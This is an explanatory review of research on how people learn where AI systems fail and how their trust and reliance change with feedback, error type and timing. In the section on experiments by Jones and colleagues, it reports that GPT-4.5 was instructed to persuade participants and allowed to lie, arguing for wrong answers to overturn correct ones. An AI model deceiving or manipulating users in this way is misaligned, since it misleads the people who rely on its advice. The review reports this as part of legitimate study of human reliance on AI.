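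The average participant began with a *b* of 0.60 and a *w* of 0.69. When the AI reported 80% confidence, she therefore put its chance of being right at about 83%. If the AI is then wrong, her prediction error is −0.83. With a learning rate of 0.18 throughout, *b* falls to 0.45 and *w* to 0.48. The next time the AI reports 80% confidence, she will put its chance of being right at about 75%.

The same mistake also makes her worry less when the AI's confidence is low, because she now thinks its stated confidence is a poorer guide. When the AI states 20% confidence, her belief that it is right rises from 41% to 45%.

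The rate of 0.18 is only an illustration. Li and Steyvers centred their assumptions on it before fitting the model, and the average rates they found for the overconfident and underconfident AIs ranged from 0.04 to 0.55. With the overconfident AI, people adjusted their baseline trust faster after a failure (0.46) than after a success (0.29). With the underconfident AI, they adjusted it faster after a success (0.51) than after a failure (0.14).

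The researchers conclude that people learn most from the outcomes that best reveal how an AI's confidence differs from its accuracy. This is plausible, but they estimated six values for each person from fifty yes-or-no answers, and their model matched only 75% of individual decisions, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact rates.

According to the model's estimates of baseline trust, participants started out thinking that an answer the AI gave at 50% confidence had about a 65% chance of being right. By the last trial, this had fallen to about 13% in the overconfident group and risen to about 92% in the underconfident group.

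In the reversed group, both the successful learners and the non-learners began with a positive *w*. The successful learners ended with a *w* of −2.15, while the non-learners ended at almost exactly zero. The non-learners seem to have stopped treating high confidence as a good sign without starting to treat it as a bad one. Some of them may have stopped trying, since random answers would also produce a *w* of zero.

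All four versions gave much clearer signals than a real AI would. An ideal observer who knew how the confidence figures worked could judge 97% of the answers correctly. Li and Steyvers drew the standard AI's figures from distributions which imply that its answers at 60% confidence were right about 96% of the time, and those at 40% about 4%. Its confidence was therefore close to a yes-or-no signal. Its AUC would be above 0.99, far higher than Steyvers and colleagues found for real language models.

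Even with such a clean signal, people remained cautious. According to the fitted model, by the end the standard group thought an answer shown with 60% confidence was only about 80% likely to be right. With real confidence figures, users would see many more exceptions to the rule they were forming and would probably need far more than 50 trials to learn it.

### Weaker learning in harder tasks

In *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017), Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues tested how well people could learn where a real AI fails. The AI, which they called Vicki, answered questions about photographs. In one task, participants saw a photograph and a question and predicted whether Vicki would get it right, without seeing its answer. In another, they predicted which of 1,000 possible answers Vicki would give. Each person worked with a single question, such as "How many people are there?", and 100 photographs.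 One group got feedback after each of the first 50 photographs. The last 50 served as the test, with no feedback for anyone.

| | Predicting whether Vicki is right | Predicting Vicki's exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple strategy | 58.3% (always say "right") | 31.4% (always give its commonest answer to that question) |
| People without feedback | 62.7% | 21.3% |
| People with feedback | 75.8% | 51.1% |

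Feedback helped in both tasks, but it improved people's predictions of Vicki's answers more than their predictions of its failures. They had more room to improve on the answers because at first they didn't know what kinds of answers Vicki tended to give. With feedback, they noticed that it would answer "What time is it?" with "daytime" rather than a clock time, and that it seemed to estimate the number of people from the general layout of a scene instead of counting them.

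For comparison, the researchers trained a program to predict Vicki's failures from the probabilities Vicki gave to its 1,000 possible answers. After about 81,000 examples, the program was right 81% of the time. People came within about five percentage points of that after 50 examples, although each person had to learn about only one question.

Before they had any experience of Vicki, people were poor at predicting how well it would do. In a separate test on a wider range of questions, 88 people expected it to be right 75% of the time, but it was right 62% of the time. They were often optimistic about counting questions, which Vicki was bad at. Vafa and colleagues also found that an AI's weak spots weren't where people expected them.

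The evidence that feedback helps is limited, because Chandrasekaran and colleagues report only 28 participants for that comparison, across both tasks. They also tried to speed up learning by showing groups of photographs to which Vicki had given the same answer. People found these much easier during practice, guessing 69% of Vicki's answers correctly, but afterwards they did worse on single photographs (42%) than people who had practised on single photographs (51%). *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) reports the same gains from feedback. Explanations, such as maps of the parts of an image Vicki had relied on, did not significantly increase those gains.

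In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), users learned much less. The researchers recruited 58 players of Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers help Alzheimer's research by judging whether blood is flowing or stalled in clips of vessels in mouse brains. For 80 of the clips, a simulated assistant recommended an answer and was right 75% of the time. Players saw the correct answer after each of the first 40, but not after the last 40.

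The assistant made ten mistakes in each set of 40. One version made five on stalled vessels and five on flowing ones, another made nine on stalled vessels and one on flowing ones, and a third made one on stalled vessels and nine on flowing ones. The third version was right 11 times in 12 when it recommended "flowing", but only 19 times in 28 when it recommended "stalled". Players with that version could have relied on it almost completely when it recommended "flowing" and looked harder when it recommended "stalled".

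At the end, the researchers asked players which kind of vessel the assistant got wrong more often. Of the 52 who answered, 33 thought its errors fell equally on both kinds. Twelve of them were right, because they had used the even version, but the other 21 had used a lopsided one. Only 9 players with a lopsided assistant named the right kind of vessel, and 3 named the wrong kind.

The players had seen enough to do better. If the assistant had been equally likely to make errors on either kind of vessel, ten errors would split nine to one or more unevenly only about 2% of the time. But before they were asked, the players watched another 40 clips without being shown the correct answers, so they had to rely on memory. Their opinion of the assistant also improved in that time, from 2.45 to 3.32 on a 5-point scale, although the assistant was no more accurate than before.

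Stall Catchers players were probably also paying attention to their own answers. In the experiments with Vicki and the coloured dots, people only had to judge the AI. Stall Catchers players had to classify difficult clips themselves, and the feedback first showed whether their own answer was right. To learn about the assistant, they also had to compare its recommendation with the correct answer and keep track of which way it had been wrong. Most real users are in a similar position.

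Players rejected some kinds of mistake more often than others. They accepted about half of the wrong recommendations from the assistant that missed stalls, but only about a third from the one that reported stalls where there were none. Inkpen and colleagues attribute this to the players' own skills. Without help, players recognised 75% of flowing vessels but only 57% of stalled ones. When the assistant wrongly recommended "stalled", they could therefore often see that the vessel was flowing, without needing to know that the assistant tended to make this mistake.

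The same explanation may account for a more encouraging result. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022) asked 132 people to identify everyday things, such as dogs and bicycles, in 256 distorted photographs. For 192 of the photographs, people had help from one of three real image classifiers. They saw the correct answer after each photograph. With help, they came close to the best possible score, which counted a photograph as correct if either the person or the classifier would have got it right.

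Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that feedback helped people build a good mental model of the AI. They also point out that people are experts at recognising everyday things. Someone who can see a dog in the picture can reject "cat" without having learned anything about the classifier. A third possibility they raise is that having to rate their own confidence made people think harder. Because everyone got feedback, the experiment can't separate these explanations.

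More recent work has added little direct evidence. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, had 46 people diagnose fictitious patients with a cold, flu or dengue fever, using two AI tools. The researchers chose the cases so that each tool was wrong in half of its 60 recommendations, but one tool diagnosed dengue far too often. When a participant's first diagnosis was wrong and this tool's was right, participants switched to its answer only 12% of the time, compared with 55% for the more balanced tool. They seem to have discounted the lopsided tool overall.

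But participants were never told the correct diagnosis. They had read beforehand that dengue is very rare in Europe, so they could find the tool implausible without seeing it fail. The study therefore provides little evidence about learning from outcomes. In July 2026, *Navigating AI Errors*, a conference paper on mental models in human-AI teams, noted that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors.

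### Failures too rare to learn from

The AIs in these experiments failed often. The one with the coloured dots was wrong half the time, Vicki was wrong on about 40% of its test questions, and the Stall Catchers assistant was wrong a quarter of the time. A user whose AI rarely fails may not see a failure for a long time, and she can't learn anything about where it fails until she does.

If a share *r* of all cases falls in the region, and the AI always fails there and nowhere else, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. This assumes that cases arrive at random and that the user sees every outcome. The table gives this chance for 30 trials, a common length for an experiment, and for 100 trials.

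| Share of cases in the region | See no failure in 30 trials | See at most one in 30 | See no failure in 100 trials | See at most one in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 18% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 21% | 55% | 0.6% | 4% |
| 1% | 74% | 96% | 37% | 74% |

If the AI fails on every case in a region that holds 5% of all cases, about one user in five will see no failures in 30 trials. If the region holds 1%, about three in four will see none. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a user needs 59 trials for the 5% region and 299 for the 1% region. These numbers roughly double if the AI fails on only half the cases in the region.

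These users haven't seen the AI fail, so they have no evidence about which cases it gets wrong. A perfect Bayesian learner would also think better of the AI after 30 successes in a row, and would have no reason to suspect any particular kind of case. In a short experiment, many participants who seem slow to learn about a rare failure may never have seen it.

One failure is often not enough either. The worker in the box game needed to see failures on both red and blue circles to be sure of the rule. If the region where the AI fails holds 1% of cases, about three in four users will have seen at most one failure after 100 trials.

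With the box game's payoffs, a user who never discovers a region of this size loses only 0.16 cents a trial, so not knowing about it matters mainly where a single mistake does serious harm. In those settings, learning from her own failures would be very risky. She would do better with a warning based on many other people's cases, such as the written descriptions of error types that *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) derives from an AI's past mistakes.

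## How a few striking errors distort the picture

A user who sees one or two failures in a hundred trials may remember them far better than the successes. This is especially likely when an error is salient, meaning that it draws more attention than others, for example because the case looked easy or the mistake was expensive.

Suppose the doctor's system predicts that an obviously very sick patient won't return to hospital, but he returns within a week. The doctor may lower her estimate of the system's overall accuracy. She may misjudge where it fails, deciding that it is unreliable for very sick patients when it actually fails on patients with missing blood tests. Or she may stop using it. Each of these can happen without the others. For example, if she thinks the system fails only on very sick patients, she may keep trusting it with everyone else. Most experiments have measured people's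 estimates of accuracy or their use of the AI, and few have checked where people expected it to fail.

### Mistakes on easy cases

The idea that mistakes on easy tasks are especially damaging predates today's AI. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, a paper on imperfect automation, credits it partly to Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006). In their experiments, people searched for targets with an automated aid that missed some targets on either easy or hard trials. The misses on easy trials undermined people's trust in the aid.

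A mistake on an easy case might count for more because people notice it. They can see the right answer for themselves, while a mistake on a hard case may slip past them. Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, asked 225 people to judge fictitious classifiers that sorted sentences by whether the writer wanted a laptop or a jacket. Three of the classifiers were right 73% of the time. One made its mistakes on easy sentences, such as a request for lots of pockets and a hood, another on difficult sentences, and the third on ambiguous sentences that could have been about either product. People thought the classifier that failed on easy sentences was the least accurate, and the one that failed on ambiguous sentences the most accurate.

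This experiment measured only estimates of overall accuracy. Participants also seem to have judged the labels by their own reading of the sentences. When a classifier got every label right, they still rated it less accurate if some of the sentences were difficult or impossible, presumably because some correct labels looked wrong to them. Outcome feedback should remove this part of the effect, since it reveals the hard mistakes as well as the easy ones.

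### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

Even people who notice every mistake may also draw a stronger conclusion from a mistake on an easy task. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people judge an AI much as they would a student. In their model, the user assumes that performance depends on the AI's ability and the difficulty of the task. A weak student fails more often than a strong one on every question, but the ratio between their failure rates is largest on easy questions. Failing an easy question is therefore strong evidence of low ability, and passing a hard one is strong evidence of high ability.

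The trouble comes from the user's idea of what is difficult. Dreyfuss and Raux assume that she sees

difficulty for the AI = *λ* × difficulty for people + (1 − *λ*) × actual difficulty for the AI,

where *λ*, between 0 and 1, is the degree of projection. At 1, she assumes that the AI finds hard exactly what people find hard.

They derive this formula by modeling a user whose initial best guess is that difficulty for the AI matches difficulty for people, and who adjusts that guess using unreliable information about the AI. If *s*² is the variance of the noise in that information, and *h*² is the variance she expects in difficulty for the AI around difficulty for people, then *λ* = *s*²/(*s*² + *h*²). When the two variances are equal, *λ* is 0.5. If experience cuts *s*² to a ninth of *h*², *λ* falls to 0.1. On this account, people should project less as they see more outcomes.

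To test the model, Dreyfuss and Raux used 414 multiple-choice questions from international school maths tests. They measured each question's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82% of the questions right, and it missed roughly one in five whether people found the questions easy or hard.

Before seeing any outcomes, participants expected ChatGPT to fail more often on harder questions, which it did not. The 911 people who predicted its answers gave it about a 90% chance of being right on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest. Another 222 people predicted the answers of a randomly chosen person, and their estimates fell from 85% to 30%.

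Participants then saw whether ChatGPT had got a different question right, and revised their estimate for a hard one. The fitted results imply that a failure on an easy question lowered the estimate by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard question, compared with about 11 points more for human test-takers. The gap for ChatGPT was larger after successes, with a success on a hard question raising the estimate by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one. The reaction to easy failures was modest, and this part of the experiment measured only how one outcome changed one estimate.

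### Projection after many outcomes

A second experiment comes closer to testing whether people learn where an AI fails. Participants assigned 60 maths questions, one at a time, to either a person or an AI, and saw whether each answer was right. People were right on 78% of the easy questions and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI was right on 66% of both. At the end, participants decided who should answer ten more questions of each kind.

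The best plan was to give the AI only the hard questions, which would yield about 14.4 correct answers in 20. Using the AI for everything would yield 13.2, and using people for everything 10.1. But in the model, a user who projects fully will never settle on the best plan. If she sees the AI beat people on hard questions, she concludes that it is more able than they are and must beat them on easy questions too.

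The researchers tried to vary the degree of projection by presenting the AI in two ways. One group met "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing. The other group met a "black box". In the Morgan group, 34% used the AI for everything, compared with 15% in the black-box group. Fewer people chose the best plan with Morgan (55%) than with the black box (73%). The black-box description also lowered people's overall expectations of the AI, but the difference in using it for everything remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

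The full-projection model fails for most of these people, since more than half found the best plan even with Morgan. The benefit of the black box is also less certain than it looks from the percentages, which come from 117 people. In an earlier sample of 309, people with the black box were also less likely to use the AI for everything, but they were no more likely to make the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think many people in that sample had misjudged which questions were hard for humans, so in the second sample they labelled the two kinds of question "grade school" and "high school".

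### Strange answers from a parenting chatbot

The field experiment used Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website. Dewey matches each question to one of a stock of answers that people have checked, rather than writing a new one, so its typical mistake is to give a good answer to a different question. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one and advice on baby food brands are both useless, but the first is an understandable mistake and the second is a strange one.

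Dreyfuss and Raux recruited 905 people who had children, were expecting a child or were trying to have one, and showed each five real exchanges with Dewey. The first three answers were useful and the last two were not. The last two were understandable mistakes for one group and strange ones for the other, but separate raters had judged both kinds equally useless.

Estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% further after the strange mistakes than after the understandable ones, and trust ratings fell 75% further. When participants could choose between a link to Dewey and a link to parenting articles, 39% of those who had seen strange mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) used Dewey. These numbers are so small that the choice of link is better evidence.

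The experiment found effects both on people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy and on their use of it, but it didn't measure which questions they thought Dewey would get wrong. Strange mistakes may also have been easier to notice. The raters were told to check carefully whether each answer was useful, but a participant reading quickly might mistake advice on installing a car seat for a helpful answer.

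### When the stronger reaction is justified

Dreyfuss and Raux don't call projection an error. A new user knows little about how an AI works, and how hard a task is for people may be her best guide to whether the AI will get it right. Whether she should react more strongly to a mistake on an easy task depends on whether the AI tends to fail where people do.

Suppose an AI is equally likely to be weak or strong. A weak one fails on 30% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones, while a strong one fails on 2% of easy cases and 30% of hard ones. After a failure on an easy case, the chance that the AI is weak is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.02), or 94%. After a failure on a hard case, it is 0.70/(0.70 + 0.30), or 70%.

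Now suppose that the AI's failures don't depend on how difficult a case is for humans. A weak AI fails on 50% of both easy and hard cases, and a strong one on 16%. These are the same averages as before if half the cases are easy. A failure on either an easy or a hard case then makes it 76% likely that the AI is weak.

| What the user sees | Chance the AI is weak, if it finds hard what people find hard | Chance the AI is weak, if human difficulty doesn't matter |
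|---|---|---|
| Failure on an easy case | 94% | 76% |
| Failure on a hard case | 70% | 76% |
| Success on an easy case | 42% | 37% |
| Success on a hard case | 30% | 37% |

A user who wrongly assumes that the AI struggles with the same cases people do will overreact to a failure on an easy case and slightly underreact to one on a hard case. She will also misjudge where the AI is likely to fail. After seeing it fail on one easy case, she is still too optimistic about easy cases, expecting it to fail on 28% of them, and far too pessimistic about hard ones, expecting it to fail on 68%. The correct forecast is 42% for both.

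More experience corrects a user's view of the AI's ability only if she sees the right cases. Suppose the AI is strong and fails on 16% of cases, whether easy or hard. If she uses it for 50 easy and 50 hard cases and sees 8 failures of each kind, she will correctly conclude that it is strong. But if she uses it only for the 50 easy cases, she will conclude from the 8 failures that it is weak, at odds of about 1,900 to 1, because she expects a strong AI to fail about once. Someone who didn't project human difficulty onto the AI would be convinced by the same 50 outcomes that it is strong.

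AI failures follow human difficulty more closely in some systems than in others. ChatGPT's failures on the maths questions had almost no relation to how hard the questions were for people, though Dreyfuss and Raux don't claim that this old model represents newer ones. In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023), people's accuracy was only mildly related to image classifiers' confidence, and people did better than the classifiers on images where the classifiers had low confidence. But the classifiers tended to make the same mistakes as one another. People may therefore predict an AI's failures better from experience with a similar AI than from their own sense of what is difficult.

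### An experiment where easy mistakes made little difference

AI can fail at tasks people find easy while succeeding at tasks they find hard, a pattern AI researchers call the "jagged frontier." Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether this pattern discourages people from using AI. They expected errors on easy tasks to reduce use more than errors on hard ones.

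The study's 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, ranging from three boxes in a row to seven boxes with a fork. Before seeing each result, they guessed whether the tool would succeed. The researchers had arranged for the tool to fail one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then saw a summary of the results, including the percentage of errors.

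Next, participants bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what they think the chance is worth. Participants didn't learn whether their own attempts had succeeded until the end of the study.

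More errors lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. People who had seen errors on easy tasks bid an average of 23 cents, compared with 25 for those who had seen errors on hard tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nor did it grow significantly with the number of errors. The estimate is precise enough to make a gap of 5 cents, the size the researchers considered meaningful, unlikely. A gap of 2 or 3 cents is still possible, which is about as much as two extra errors lowered the bid.

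The bids were also a blunt measure. Someone who cares only about her average winnings should bid half a cent for each percentage point of success she expects. If she expects to match the success rate she has just seen, her bid should be 20 cents lower after five errors (50% success) than after one (90%), but the average bid was only 6 cents lower. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have doubted their own skill as well as the tool's. Since bids changed so little with the number of errors, they could easily fail to show a smaller effect of which tasks had gone wrong.

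The other evidence in the study is mixed. On a questionnaire, participants' expectations of how useful AI would be fell more after easy errors than after hard ones, but the difference was significant only on a one-sided test. Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five easy errors bid less than those who saw five hard ones. Anthis and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be tested again.

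To explain the main result, they distinguish between alignment and clarity. Alignment is how well the AI's pattern of successes and failures matches what the user expected. Clarity is how sure the user is about what the AI can and can't do. A calculator is nothing like a person, but people know exactly what it is good for and use it without hesitation. In the experiment, errors on simple diagrams were less aligned with expectations than errors on complex ones, but both patterns were probably about equally easy to see, because the tasks ran in order of difficulty, up or down, and all the errors fell at one end.

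This explanation is plausible but untested. Anthis and colleagues propose an experiment in which the errors depend on something obscure, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels, or follow no pattern. They expect unclear errors to reduce use more than unexpected ones. The summary that participants saw may also have mattered. People who have just read that the tool failed three times in ten have little reason to overestimate its error rate, however silly the errors looked. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants saw only one outcome and no summary in the maths experiment.

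Average bids also can't show whether people knew where the tool would fail. A user who had learned that it failed on simple diagrams should have bid less for those and more for complex ones. But her average bid could be the same as that of someone who had noticed only how many errors the tool made.

### Early and late errors

The damage from an error may depend on when it happens, and simple learning rules give different predictions about this. Suppose an AI gets 19 of 20 cases right, and a user initially believes it is right 80% of the time. If she weights all outcomes equally and gives her initial belief the weight of ten cases, her estimate ends at 90% whether the failure came first or last. If she instead moves her estimate a tenth of the way towards each new outcome, it ends at 96% when the failure came first and 88% when it came last. Neither rule makes an early error more damaging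 than a late one in the long run.

Some experiments have found that early errors do more damage. In two experiments, *When Algorithms Err* found that the effect of a substantial error on later use depends on whether it comes early or late, and on the algorithm's role in the decision. Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI*, which despite its title is about the timing of errors, found that people lose more trust when an AI fails early, even if it is accurate afterwards, and are generally more forgiving of later errors. They are also more willing to rely on an AI when they can adjust how much they depend on it.

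An early failure can do lasting harm to a user's trust if she gives up before she sees the successes that would have changed her mind. Her first impression may also affect how she interprets later outcomes. But when Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) had 208 people judge 14 legal cases before and after getting advice from an algorithm, trust fell after both early and late errors. In some robot studies, a failure at the end of a task has harmed trust more than one at the start, as the second learning rule predicts.

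The effect of an error also depends on when researchers measure trust. If they ask right after the failure, an early error tends to affect trust more, because the user has little other experience to set against it. If they ask at the end of the session, a late error is fresher in her memory.

Lower trust can be an improvement for someone who has stopped checking. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with a fault-diagnosis aid before it first failed. Failures changed both people's trust and their complacency more than correct recommendations did.

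A full test would vary both the amount of experience and the kind of error. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026), published in *Human Factors* in March, varies how much people use a decision aid and how salient its errors are. It examines both the sensitivity and the calibration of their reliability estimates. The distinction matters because a salient error could harm calibration but not sensitivity, so that someone rates every aid 20 points too low but can still tell a good aid from a bad one.

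### Misses and false alarms

Warning systems can fail by staying silent when there is danger or by sounding when there is none. Researchers call acting on an alarm "compliance" and trusting the silence "reliance", a narrower sense of the word than usual.

Suppose a drone pilot faces 100 situations, 10 of which would lead to a collision. Warning aid A misses 5 of the 10 and never gives a false alarm. Warning aid B catches all 10 but gives 5 false alarms. Both are right 95% of the time. A's alarms are always right, but 5 of the 95 situations in which it stays silent would lead to a collision. B is always right when it is silent, but 5 of its 15 alarms are false. A pilot who has learned where each aid fails should act on A's alarms at once but keep watching when A is silent. With B, she can relax when it is silent but should check its alarms.

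Earlier research had found that misses and false alarms affect people's behaviour differently, possibly because false alarms are usually more noticeable. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) made the two kinds of error equally noticeable. They had 68 people monitor simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid that tended either to miss threats or to give false alarms. Trust fell by similar amounts with both aids, but people complied more with the aid that missed threats and relied more on the one that gave false alarms.

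This is some of the best evidence that people can learn where an aid fails, and their trust ratings would not have shown it. But they had an easy cue, because they could tell which kind of error to expect from whether the aid sounded an alarm or stayed silent.

How much trouble an error causes can also affect how accurate a system seems. Papenmeier and colleagues cite research by Kocielnik and others on a system that picked out meetings from emails. People judged it less accurate when the researchers had set it to avoid false entries than when they had set it to avoid overlooking meetings. A user may find it easier to delete a false entry than to discover that a meeting is missing.

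### Giving up on the AI

The best-known research on abandoning an algorithm is a set of five studies by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), described by Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*. Participants predicted outcomes such as the success of business students or the number of airline passengers leaving each US state. Some first watched an algorithm make forecasts, some watched a person, and others watched both or neither. They then chose whose forecasts to rely on. People who had seen the algorithm make mistakes were much less likely to choose it, even when it had done better than the person. Researchers call this algorithm aversion.

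A sharp fall in use doesn't by itself show that people exaggerated the error. If a worker in the box game puts the AI's accuracy at 82% and gives that estimate the weight of ten cases, one failure should lower it to 75%. That is below the break-even point, so she should override everything. Dietvorst and colleagues' result is harder to excuse because some of the people who rejected the algorithm had seen it outperform the alternative.

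Later research suggests that the aversion depends on circumstances. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022) compared reactions to errors by an AI and a human forecaster in two experiments, and found that the strength of the aversion varied. Tariq and colleagues tested one possible reason, that people are harder on whichever option is unusual. They gave 1,199 people a written scenario about college admissions or loudspeaker quality control. The scenario described either people or algorithms as the normal way to do the job, used for ten years and by 85% of the industry. A person or an algorithm then made a set number of mistakes, such as missing 16 of 30 students who would fail to graduate.

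The table shows how many participants still recommended whichever one had made the mistakes.

| Scenario and usual method | Person made the mistakes | Algorithm made the mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions, usually people | 55% | 11% |
| Admissions, usually algorithms | 18% | 19% |
| Loudspeakers, usually people | 48% | 6% |
| Loudspeakers, usually algorithms | 7% | 31% |

When the algorithm was the normal choice, the preference for people disappeared in one scenario and reversed in the other. But participants still judged the algorithm's mistakes more harshly than a person's in every version, so people can recommend using an algorithm even when they think worse of its mistakes. In the admissions scenario, the gap in how serious and worrying they found the mistakes shrank from 0.78 to 0.31 points on a 6-point scale when the algorithm was the normal choice.

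Tariq and colleagues see this as a preference for the status quo. Some of it may be sensible, however, since ten years of use across most of an industry is evidence that a method works. Their participants also read about a single test and never used either method, so the results don't show how long people would keep using a familiar AI if they saw it make repeated mistakes.

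## What happens when no outcome is shown

Users can react to an AI's mistake only if they find out about it. People often ask an AI about things they don't know, and nobody tells them later whether the answer was right. Jones and colleagues ran four experiments on how people's reliance on an AI develops over several conversations and how much this depends on seeing the right answers.

### Track records with and without feedback

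In each experiment, participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and stated their confidence. They then discussed five of those questions with an adviser and answered them again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5. It built up a track record over the first four conversations by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers measured how often it changed the participant's mind.

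In the first experiment, 123 students saw the right answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the model persuaded 95% of students if it had been right in all four earlier ones, 80% if it had been right in half of them and 61% if it had been wrong in all of them. In the second experiment, another 128 students had the same kind of conversations but never saw the right answers. The model persuaded 90%, 88% and 89% of these students in the same three conditions, so its earlier mistakes made almost no difference to how persuasive it was.

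With feedback, students came to rely on the three versions to different degrees. The table shows how often students in the first experiment adopted the model's answer when it disagreed with theirs.

| The model's record | First conversation | Fourth conversation | Fifth conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Right half the time | 77% | 54% | 80% |
| Always wrong | 56% | 35% | 61% |

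The model had no record yet in the first conversation, so its record can't explain the gap there. The always-wrong model had the harder task of arguing against students who were right and felt sure of it. The changes from the first conversation to the fourth are more informative, although each figure is based on only about 20 students. Students' confidence in their own answer averaged only 21% on the fifth question, compared with 91% on the earlier ones, so the jump in the fifth conversation doesn't mean that they forgave the model.

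Without feedback, people's reliance did not change systematically from one conversation to the next. Jones and colleagues conclude that reliance on language models starts high and falls when people see evidence of error, rather than growing as a model proves reliable.

The students without feedback did notice some of the errors. In the first conversation, the model persuaded 88% of the students who disagreed with it when it argued for the right answer, and 54% when it argued for the wrong one. Afterwards, students also rated the always-wrong model as incorrect more often than the always-right one, at 4.0 against 3.0 on a 7-point scale. But they gave the half-right model 4.0 as well, and none of this affected whether they followed the model's advice in the fifth conversation. The researchers suggest that students were sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the model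 was unreliable.

### When a good record misleads

The first two experiments took place at different times, so the students in them may have differed in other ways. In a third experiment, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. The model was either always right or always wrong in the first four rounds. Some students had conversations with it, while others saw only a one-line hint naming its answer. For the last round, the researchers chose the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The model argued for the wrong answer, so everyone it persuaded gave up a correct one.

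| What students saw | The model's record | Persuaded, with feedback | Persuaded, without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |
| Hint | Always right | 25% | 19% |
| Hint | Always wrong | 6% | 16% |

The paper's headline figures (67% against 21% with feedback, and 38% against 48% without) are in the two conversation rows. They cover one final question for each of 203 students and are not averages over the four experiments. Without feedback, the 10-point gap in favour of the always-wrong model was not statistically significant.

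Feedback made students much less likely to give up a correct answer if they had a bad model, but more likely if they had a good one. Students with the good model had learned that it was reliable, which was true of the first four questions, and they had no reason from its record to doubt its answer to the fifth. This suggests that a good record can increase reliance. With roughly 50 students in each group, a difference between 67% and 38% is unlikely to be due to chance.

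The fourth experiment supports the same conclusion. The adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and was right either every time or half the time. The 263 people taking advice were adults recruited online, and all got feedback. In the first conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with, while human advisers persuaded 50%. By the last conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, who often had to defend answers they knew little about, the record made no significant difference (51% and 45%).

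The rise from 83% to 90% for GPT-5 was not statistically significant either, which Jones and colleagues take as further evidence that trust is lost rather than gained. But a rise was hard to detect in this comparison because GPT-5 and the human advisers argued for the right answer in 80% of the first conversations counted and only about half of the last ones. In a follow-up analysis, the researchers compared the last conversation with first conversations in which the adviser's answer was equally likely to be right or wrong. In that comparison, a perfect record raised GPT-5's success from 74% to 90%. The evidence for a rise was weaker when they used all the first conversations and adjusted for whether the answer was right. The finding that reliance starts high is well supported, but reliance can probably rise a little too.

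These experiments differ from ordinary use. GPT-4.5 was told to persuade people and was allowed to lie, whereas most AI errors are unintended. Participants had only five short conversations and earned nothing for a correct answer. The first three experiments used students at one American university, and everyone in the fourth got feedback, so the results without feedback come only from those students. The model's errors also didn't depend on the kind of question, so students could learn how often it was right but had no failure region to find.

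### Agreement as a substitute for outcomes

A user who never sees outcomes can still compare the AI's answers with her own. If she is sure of an answer and the AI disagrees, she may reasonably decide that the AI is wrong. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, call this the agreement-in-confidence heuristic. They tested it with virtual human advisers, not AI. In their first experiment, 46 people judged which of two boxes held more dots, heard a recorded voice give an opinion, and could then revise their answer. The four voices differed in accuracy and in how well their confidence matched it. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback. Both groups came to value the voices that were more accurate and those whose confidence better matched their accuracy.

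How well this works depends on the user's own accuracy. If she is right with probability *a*, the adviser is right with probability *b*, and their mistakes are independent, then on questions with two possible answers they will agree with probability

*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

The researchers adjusted the dots task so that people were right about 71% of the time. An adviser who is right 80% of the time would then agree with them on 63% of trials, and one who is right 60% of the time would agree on 54%. A 20-point difference in accuracy therefore produces only about an 8-point difference in agreement. If the user counts only the cases where she feels sure, and is right on 95% of those, the two advisers agree with her 77% and 59% of the time. That 18-point gap is close to the real difference in accuracy, so it makes sense to give more weight to confident judgements.

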